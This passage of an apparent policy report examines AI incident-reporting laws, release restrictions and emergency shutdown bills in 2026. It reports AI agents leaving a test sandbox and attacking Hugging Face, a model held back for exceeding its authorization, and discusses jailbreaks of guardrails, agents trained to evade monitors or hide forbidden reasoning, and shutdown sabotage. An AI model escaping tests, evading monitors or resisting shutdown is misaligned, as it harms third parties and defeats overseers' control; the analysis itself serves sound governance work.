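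The laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%, according to the published estimate. The estimate in the working version was 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%, so the true effect could be quite small. The Journalist's Resource reports that a 6.1% reduction would be worth about $93 million, based on an average of 239,000 reports a year.

The estimate deserves some caution. The abstract describes it as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the data covered reported theft from all causes. Breaches accounted for at most about 35% of thefts with a known cause, so for the total to fall by 6%, theft from breaches would have had to fall by about a sixth. That is a lot to expect from letters that many people ignored. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notices. After a breach at the data broker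 ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring it offered. An earlier draft of the study found no statistically significant effect, which makes the later result less reassuring. The draft did not show that the laws didn't work, and the blog post *Please read more carefully* rightly criticized a trade publication for reading it that way.

Vaaler repeated the analysis with a longer series. For 2005 to 2010 he found a reduction of about 5%, close to the original result. For 2005 to 2019 the estimate shrank to about 3% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. He concludes that the laws don't work, but his margin of error runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of 2.5%, which includes the original estimate. The comparison between states also became less informative over time, because large companies have customers in nearly every state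 and had to comply with California's law long before the last states passed theirs.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, asked whether some provisions work better than others, a more useful question for anyone drafting a new law. For each state that adopted a provision, he built an artificial comparison state from a weighted average of states that had not. He chose the weights so that identity theft in the artificial state closely matched identity theft in the real state before the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the two afterwards.

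| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify consumers | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% |
| Consumers may sue | −3.4% |
| Duty covers encrypted data, for instance if the key was stolen too | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

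These figures favor telling a regulator and setting a fixed deadline instead of asking for notice "without unreasonable delay". Kesari suggests that regulators and credit agencies have more expertise and resources than the average consumer. This supports reporting agent break-ins to an authority, even if the public learns little at first.

However, the individual numbers are too uncertain to copy into a law. The artificial states matched the real ones least closely for the time limit. States that added a duty to notify the regulator may also have enforced their laws more vigorously, and the method can't separate the two effects. Romanosky and colleagues found no extra benefit from stricter laws, but they defined strictness differently and didn't test the duty to notify a regulator separately.

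### Do companies become more careful?

Identity theft can fall because consumers protect themselves, even if companies do nothing. The evidence that companies improve their security is weaker.

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found that neither the number nor the size of breaches fell after states passed these laws. But such counts are hard to interpret because a notification law reveals breaches that would have stayed secret, so the recorded number can rise while the real number falls. The same will probably happen with AI-agent break-ins if Congress passes a reporting law.

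Security practices are a better measure because they don't depend on what companies admit. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) cites a study by Raviv Murciano-Goroff, who reconstructed when about 214,000 companies had updated their web server software, before and after California's breach disclosure law. Companies based in California ended up with software 1.8% to 2.8% newer. Old software is easier to attack, so this is a modest improvement.

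*Fool Me Twice?* (2019) reports a much larger effect. Using breaches from 2005 to 2016, it found that policies that raise the cost of a breach reduced a company's later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the policy. That figure is the most favorable of several results and concerns repeat breaches, but it suggests that companies respond to the cost of a breach.

Customers may not spend less at a company after learning of a breach. In September 2014 a journalist revealed a breach at the retailer Home Depot, which estimated that criminals had stolen 56 million payment card numbers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) looked for a loss of sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. The breach involved all the stores, so the researchers compared 188 that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not, because angry customers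 could easily switch only if a Lowe's was nearby.

The study found no sign that customers had switched. The sales figures alone would not have revealed a moderate loss, because their margin of error is about plus or minus 18%. Visit counts give a more precise estimate and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison covers one retailer and would miss a loss of customers that was equal across both groups of stores, but the result weakens the idea that lost business forces companies to take care.

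Public disclosure has worked better when it let people compare companies. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study of restaurants that had to display their hygiene grades, in which inspection scores rose and foodborne illness fell. They also cite research on American factories that had to publish their toxic emissions, in which the companies whose share prices fell most afterwards cut their emissions the most. Customers learn much less from a notice of an agent break-in than from a hygiene grade, because they don't know how many runs the developer made or how many break-ins its competitors missed.

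Even when breaches are public, the records may be hard to use. Vaaler counted only 19 states with searchable online archives of breach notices. When he looked for a 2021 leak involving 3 million Volkswagen owners and prospective buyers, some archives described it in detail while others didn't mention it. A federal law that only required developers to issue notices could produce similarly inconsistent records.

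### Aviation's two systems

Aviation separates accident investigation from the collection of near-miss reports. In the United States, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents. The board can subpoena evidence, and it publishes its findings on the probable cause along with recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the board, has the power to fine airlines or ground their planes.

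Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report less serious events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish the people who report, runs the system with the FAA and removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports promptly, the FAA waives penalties such as suspending the pilot's license. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule if it learns of the event from another source. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

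Some near-miss reporting is compulsory. Gailmard and colleagues also list a system under which pilots and controllers must report near collisions in the air. Aviation therefore requires reports of events that are serious and easy to define, and offers protection in exchange for information about the rest.

Gailmard and colleagues credit compulsory incident reporting by airlines and manufacturers with helping to reduce deaths and near misses. This is plausible, but it's hard to tell how much reporting contributed. Over the same decades, planes got more reliable engines and automatic collision warnings, and pilots' training improved. The rules also took effect across the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare states as the identity-theft studies did. The number of voluntary reports is also a poor guide, because it can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when pilots come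 to trust the system.

### How well the analogies fit AI developers

A law for AI agents would cover far fewer companies than either of these systems, so a regulator could warn every frontier developer about a newly discovered failure on the same afternoon and follow up with each of them. A handful of security teams are also more likely to read a warning than millions of consumers are to act on a letter.

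Reports from AI companies would be hard to keep anonymous. NASA can hide the identity of a pilot who files a report because there are many thousands of pilots. But if a report described an unreleased model that coordinates with hundreds of copies of itself, competitors could probably work out which of the few developers had written it. AI companies would therefore have to rely more on legal protection. With so few companies, researchers would also struggle to measure whether the law worked.

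Aviation's reporting protections mostly cover individuals, and AI developers' staff may need the same. OpenAI's on-call employees examined an alert on 27 June and advised against stopping the test. With a confidential reporting system, an employee who disagreed with such a decision could report it even if the company had decided that nothing reportable had happened.

Models also change much faster than aircraft. A report about a faulty part can protect passengers for years because an airliner may fly for decades. A developer may replace a model within months, so a report on its unusual behavior could be out of date before the regulator has finished studying it. But many of the failures in 2026 had little to do with a particular model. They happened because someone had left a network connection open or agents had found a flaw in a shared package store. Developers will keep using the same kinds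 of infrastructure with later models, so a report that describes the whole setup should stay useful for longer.

The analogy with aviation is weakest on detection. Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit another plane, but OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Data breaches are a better comparison here. Home Depot apparently didn't know that its customers' card numbers had been stolen until a journalist reported it, several months after the theft began.

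Self-driving cars are partly comparable to AI agents. Gailmard and colleagues describe a federal rule that requires developers of automated driving systems to submit crash data within a day, which helps regulators find software faults and order recalls quickly. Like AI developers, these companies are few and update their software often. But a crash leaves a damaged car and often a witness, while an agent may copy a file without its developer or the victim noticing.

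### A duty to report could reward companies for not looking

If companies must report only the incidents they find, those that look less will have fewer to report. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) notes that organizations with weak security may be unable to detect even ordinary breaches. Punishing these organizations for failing to report wouldn't help, because they don't know a breach has occurred.

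A regulator also has trouble telling whether a company hid a breach or never detected it. Laube and Böhme (2016) modeled a law that requires companies to report breaches to an authority, and assumed that an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't make this distinction. A high penalty then punishes honest companies whose monitoring missed a breach, while a low one doesn't deter concealment. They found that it may be hard to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm, even if reports are very effective at reducing losses.

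The risk that companies avoid looking for incidents may depend on how a regulator enforces the law. An earlier model in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) found that a reporting duty can lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Under some enforcement practices, companies instead shift their spending from detection to prevention. Neither model includes AI agents, but they show why a law should address monitoring as well as reporting.

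The best reply is a minimum monitoring duty. A developer could choose its own tools but would have to keep logs that its agents can't alter, watch high-risk tests as they run, and review a random sample of the others. A regulator could then penalize the developer for failing to monitor, which is much easier to prove from the developer's own records than what the developer knew.

An outside auditor could also test the developer's monitoring by planting records of fake incidents. Suppose the auditor plants 50 and the developer's staff find 30, a detection rate of 60%. If the developer reported 12 real incidents in the same period, the true number was probably closer to 20. This estimate assumes that the fake incidents are as hard to spot as the real ones, which would take some skill to arrange, but it would be far more informative than the reported number alone.

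### Fear of a shutdown could encourage concealment

In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz cites Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia. Laseter thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they feared "automatically" triggering punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. He wants policy to maximize rapid disclosure and joint repair.

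There is evidence that companies hide ordinary breaches. *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws* notes that fewer than 0.05% of American companies reported a breach over eight years, while 88% of companies in a British survey had experienced data theft in 2009 alone. The two figures come from different countries and count different things, so the gap doesn't measure concealment. But the thesis identifies damage to reputation as a major reason for breaking notification laws, and finds that penalties improve compliance when authorities enforce them.

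To deter developers from hiding an incident, the penalty might have to be several times the cost of reporting it. Suppose reporting would cost a developer $50 million in delays, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out anyway. If it does, the developer pays the same $50 million plus a penalty for concealment. On these made-up figures, hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the penalty exceeds $200 million, while California's maximum for failing to report is $1 million.

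Raising the penalty is only one way to change the result. If audits increased the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty above $50 million would be enough. If a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for companies that report promptly, also cut the cost of reporting to $10 million, the law would need no extra penalty, because a company that hid the incident would still face a 50% chance of losing $50 million, or $25 million on average. Companies don't always decide this way, and an employee may disclose an incident that the company wants to hide. Even so, the calculation suggests that a safe harbor and outside audits work better together than separately.

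Chris Parker, Laseter's colleague, compares the problem to product recalls. According to Buie-Moltz, Parker says companies sometimes find defects that neither customers nor regulators can see, so they need incentives to disclose them and credible consequences if they don't act. The comparison has limits, since a carmaker can replace a faulty part, while an AI system may behave differently with each new task.

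A safe harbor shouldn't protect a company that knowingly ignores a danger, and regulators still need the power to stop a test while agents are attacking someone. If reporting removed every consequence, the law would also lose whatever deterrent effect *Fool Me Twice?* found. A reasonable compromise would be to waive penalties for accidents that companies report on time, but punish poor monitoring, late reports and failure to fix the fault. Under that compromise, Laseter's concern would apply mostly to automatic shutdowns and much less to compulsory reporting.

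### Minor reports could swamp the agency

Gailmard and colleagues warn that vague or broad rules can overwhelm an agency with poor reports and hide the important ones. The agency may also be small. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

Kesari estimates that identity theft reports rose by almost 5% under laws without an exemption for low-risk breaches, which required companies to disclose even breaches they considered harmless. Consumers may have started ignoring the notices. More notices may also have prompted more people to report identity theft that had already happened, though Kesari sees little evidence for this.

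Gailmard and colleagues recommend at first requiring reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and keeping other reports voluntary. The agency could widen the rules once it had learned to handle the reports, as US drug regulators did with one of their monitoring systems. This approach is sensible for ordinary users of AI, who are numerous and often lack technical knowledge. It seems too lenient for frontier developers, because voluntary systems tend to miss many events and some minor events turn out to be warnings, such as the agents' notes in OpenAI's package store, which looked trivial in May.

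Aggregated reports would avoid some of this loss. A developer could report each unauthorized entry into an outside system immediately, and send a quarterly count of lesser violations along with the number of runs. The agency could then request the full records for a few randomly chosen violations. Eurasia Review adds that common templates and shared testing facilities would keep the cost of compliance manageable for smaller developers.

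### Published details could help attackers

A published account of a break-in could teach attackers how to repeat it, and confidential reporting avoids most of that danger. Under a proposal in Eurasia Review, regulators and affected organizations would receive detailed technical reports, while the public would receive a summary of what happened, what the investigation could not establish, and what the developer did to prevent it from happening again.

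A government archive of confidential reports describing unrepaired flaws at several AI companies would attract spies. The agency could reduce this risk by leaving the most dangerous material with the developer and inspecting it there, or by deleting it once everyone affected had installed a repair. It should still publish attack methods once the danger has passed, because small companies outside the reporting system need to know about them.

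### Fewer visible incidents may not mean safer agents

A developer that has to report every escape might train its models until the reports stop. The training could teach agents not to attempt escapes, or it could teach them to avoid the behavior that the developer's monitors recognize, and the incident record would look the same in either case.

Outside investigators of the July attack relied heavily on what the agents wrote as they reasoned. If a developer trained its models to stop writing about forbidden actions, the agents could keep taking those actions while the next investigators lost their best evidence. A reporting law might increase this risk by giving developers a reason to want their monitors to catch fewer incidents.

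A law could reduce the temptation by requiring a developer to report what it changed after each incident. A fix such as closing an open network connection is easy to check. If the developer retrained the model, it should report whether the training used the same monitors that had detected the problem, because this may make those monitors less reliable. A developer could keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the result.

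Outside auditors could then repeat the original test. Eurasia Review suggests that, before resuming work, a developer should reproduce the failure where safe and show that the new controls withstand a similar challenge. The auditors would need to vary the task and use monitoring that the model did not encounter in training. An agent that behaves well only under familiar monitoring might fail such a test, but passing it would not prove an agent safe.

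## How are releases of powerful models restricted?

Limits on release control who may use a model and what they may do with it, whereas a disclosure rule leaves a developer free to offer its model to anyone. In 2026 developers imposed most of these limits on themselves, sometimes at the government's request. The US government forced a withdrawal in June, using export law because Congress had passed no law meant for the purpose.

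The table runs from the mildest form to the most severe.

| Form | Who can use the model | Who imposed it in 2026 | Means of enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails on a general release | Anyone, but the model refuses some requests | Developers | Filters and monitoring on the provider's servers | Claude Fable 5 |
| Trusted access | Vetted users | Developers | Identity checks and control of accounts | Claude Mythos Preview |
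| Delay | Early partners or nobody, until a later date | Developers, at the government's request | The developer's own undertaking | GPT-5.6 |
| Withdrawal | Nobody, or only exempted users, after a release | Commerce Department | Legal order | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| No release | The developer's own staff | Developers | The developer's own decision | GPT-6.1 Astra |

A developer can use any of these restrictions for a hosted model. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so its developer mostly decides whether and when to publish it.

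### Guardrails on a general release

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how guardrails work on a model that anyone can use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Its classifiers check each exchange and stop the model from answering when a request looks like dangerous hacking. They block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic also adds a "safety margin" by blocking some requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate customers.

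A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its guardrails, and Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak only lets the user into the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's guardrails before the release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expects that someone eventually will, so it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut them down.

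Providers decide how tightly to restrict their own models. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. When it began releasing Astra two days later, the general version refused advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

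### Trusted access

Anthropic was more cautious with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to a limited number of trusted organizations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so they could start finding and patching vulnerabilities before the model reached more people.

Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to every customer and relied on guardrails to stop it from providing exploits for unknown flaws (Uren, 2026, *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*). Security workers who ran into refusals could verify their identity to have the guardrails relaxed. Customers who proved they were legitimate defenders could also get specialized versions with more advanced cyber capabilities and fewer restrictions.

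A defender outside Project Glasswing had no access to Mythos Preview, but one who failed OpenAI's checks could still use the ordinary GPT-5.5. Both schemes depend on vetted people and companies keeping control of their accounts.

The two companies' levels of caution did not match any measured difference in danger between their models. Uren notes that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 possibly better than Mythos at cybersecurity tasks. Yet around the start of May, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 companies access to Mythos, the more restricted model. The White House made no such objection to GPT-5.5.

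Anthropic kept Glasswing for its next generation of models but added a public version. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong guardrails and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer guardrails and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. The public gets most of the model's abilities, but a good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would give anyone the abilities Anthropic meant only for its partners.

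### Delays and models held back

Trusted access can also be the first stage of a delayed release. In late June OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government and then, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward broader availability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request, but the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market.

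Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests. The limits on Mythos and GPT-6 Astra mostly guard against misuse by users, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model might do by itself. No law required the decision, and OpenAI could reverse it whenever it was satisfied with the model.

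### The executive order of 2 June

The federal government's standing policy on releases is also voluntary. It rests on President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created the review of up to 30 days. Developers are supposed to submit a model before they share it with "other trusted partners", so the review is meant to come before even a limited release such as Glasswing. According to the National Law Review, the order also provides for a process to choose the partners who get early access.

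The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using benchmarks that may be classified. The rest of the framework took two months to write. Officials presented it on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) shows that most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources.

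According to these accounts, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national-security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk". Developers submit a model when it is as close to ready for launch as possible, and officials from several parts of the administration review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's employees can make only limited use of it.

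That restriction on employees is unusual, because most rules about release don't limit internal use. But it would take effect only when the model was nearly finished, after much of the developer's own testing. It probably would not have affected the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no plans to launch it.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most, which are nearly as capable as the best American models. Some smaller American companies that publish open-weight models are unhappy about this because customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

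People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". It is not strictly a license, because companies can decline a review under the June order. But in June a company learned three days after a launch that the government objected to it, which makes Thierer's description more persuasive.

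### How Commerce forced Fable 5 off the market

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes press reports that a US company took concerns of this kind to senior officials.

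On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to them. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic said the order had effectively recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

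The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to press accounts, it gave access to Mythos's unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic said it involved routine defensive work. The company tested other models and found that weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

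Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are right, the Amazon researchers' examples gave an attacker nothing new. The tests don't rule out that the same technique could have produced something worse, though Anthropic says it exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Officials may also have worried about a particular user. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a reported fear that a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but warns that the report rests on anonymous sources.

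Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, tells the user, and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle others.

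Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Because Commerce trusted these users, Mythos 5 was back in use a few days before Fable 5, even though it was the version with fewer guardrails.

On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the earlier letter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that Mythos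 5 remained limited to selected US organizations.

The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score very low for capability. A government evaluator might score it differently, but both would at least be using the same criteria.

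### Did Commerce have the power to do this?

The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring an export license for a particular customer or product, and has done so fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found nothing new in the use of such a letter but called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it shut out foreigners everywhere.

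According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter cited two powers. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that worry some factual basis, but the firm raises several legal problems.

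The most serious is probably that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send requests to it over the internet and get answers back. Commerce said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user does not obtain the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions are still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests its supporters think the department lacks it.

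Commerce also seems to have treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules covered a model's parameters or source code. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, so it is an odd basis for denying access to a Canadian.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers under the statute. Commerce lifted the controls within weeks, so the court may never rule on these questions.

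The order was harder to defend because Commerce did not publish the letter or explain why it had singled out Anthropic. Just Security reports speculation that the administration was targeting the company, which the Department of War had declared a supply-chain risk in February. Commerce may have had a good reason to act against Anthropic alone, but outsiders could not check it.

Anthropic obeyed the order while disputing it. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those conditions. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. That argument seems right as far as it goes. A workable standard has to be based on how much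 harm a jailbreak makes possible, since nobody can yet promise that there won't be one. Anthropic would benefit from clear rules that also bound its competitors, but so would any company that wanted to know in advance whether its launch was legal.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and the bill sets the same scale of harm as the state laws.

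The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another about the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

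A final order would require a written finding that gives the facts and reasons for it. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Commerce would have to publish final orders, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security, and send every order to Congress within three days. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

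The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed. This is a weakness because the Secretary could impose and lift a short withdrawal under this bill before any judge considered whether the evidence justified it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

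In a case like Fable 5's, the required finding would give more protection than the courts would. Commerce would have had to connect a jailbreak that found some software flaws to a foreseeable disaster. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon, but only if that help is not publicly available. Anthropic could have pointed out that other models gave the same help, although a related exclusion in the bill covers only information available from sources other than AI models.

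The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This may not prevent another letter like the one in June, because Commerce based that letter on the danger that foreign intelligence services would obtain the models. Officials could give the same reason again and argue that the clause did not apply.

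Since the orders could cover internal use, Commerce could in principle have stopped OpenAI's tests in July, but only if it had known about them. It might have learned of them from reports required under the bill. Auditors licensed under the bill would also have 72 hours to alert the Secretary if they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would instead require companies to be able to turn their models off. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Its text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed that it had been attacked, so the attack did not inspire the bill, or at least not its first draft.

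The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security, through the head of CISA, would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its abilities, and the danger that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, a hospital that depends on a model might need to switch to an older version before a shutdown.

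The department could order any of these steps once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days.

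The government probably could not use this bill on a model still in testing, though Brennan's question to Delangue on CBS made it sound as though it could. Under the bill's text, a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem and adds that the bill concerns systems a company offers to others, which the research model was not.

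A supporter could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that nobody was controlling the agents once they left the sandbox. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still apply. Congress could fix this by specifying that an incident counts if it affects anyone outside the test.

The table compares the powers in the two bills with the power Commerce used in June. A dash marks a point that published accounts do not settle.

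| | Commerce's June letter | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gives the order** | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| **Grounds** | National-security risk under export law | Imminent catastrophic risk | Incident that has already occurred |
| **Unreleased models** | — | Covered | Doubtful |
| **Time limit** | — | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None stated |
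| **Ways to challenge it** | Lawsuit | Hearing at Commerce; court review after a final order | Petition to the department; appeals court |
| **Maximum civil penalty for defying it** | — | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler version, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models to have a kill switch but let companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software. A single objection blocks such a request, so the failure is weak evidence of how many senators would vote for the bill.

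### Prospects in December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. House Democrats have since elected him chair of their caucus, so he will be in a good position to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass by then.

Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but the new text had not appeared a week later, so the emergency powers described here are from the July version. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would go further than either bill before a release, because it would make review compulsory.

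Before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggests that he might have to reconsider on AI, where legislation has support in both parties. Until a bill passes, developers have a voluntary review process whose terms are not public, and the Commerce Department still claims the power it used in June.

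## Which harms do release limits prevent, and which do they miss?

Release limits can keep a new hacking ability away from most criminals and hostile governments for some months, until another developer publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. They do almost nothing to prevent harm from a developer's own tests, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. They also keep the most capable models on a few companies' servers, which gives thieves more reason to break into those servers.

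### How people have misused released models

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to hack into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the group targeted roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work human hackers would normally do, and that people stepped in only a few times in each attack.

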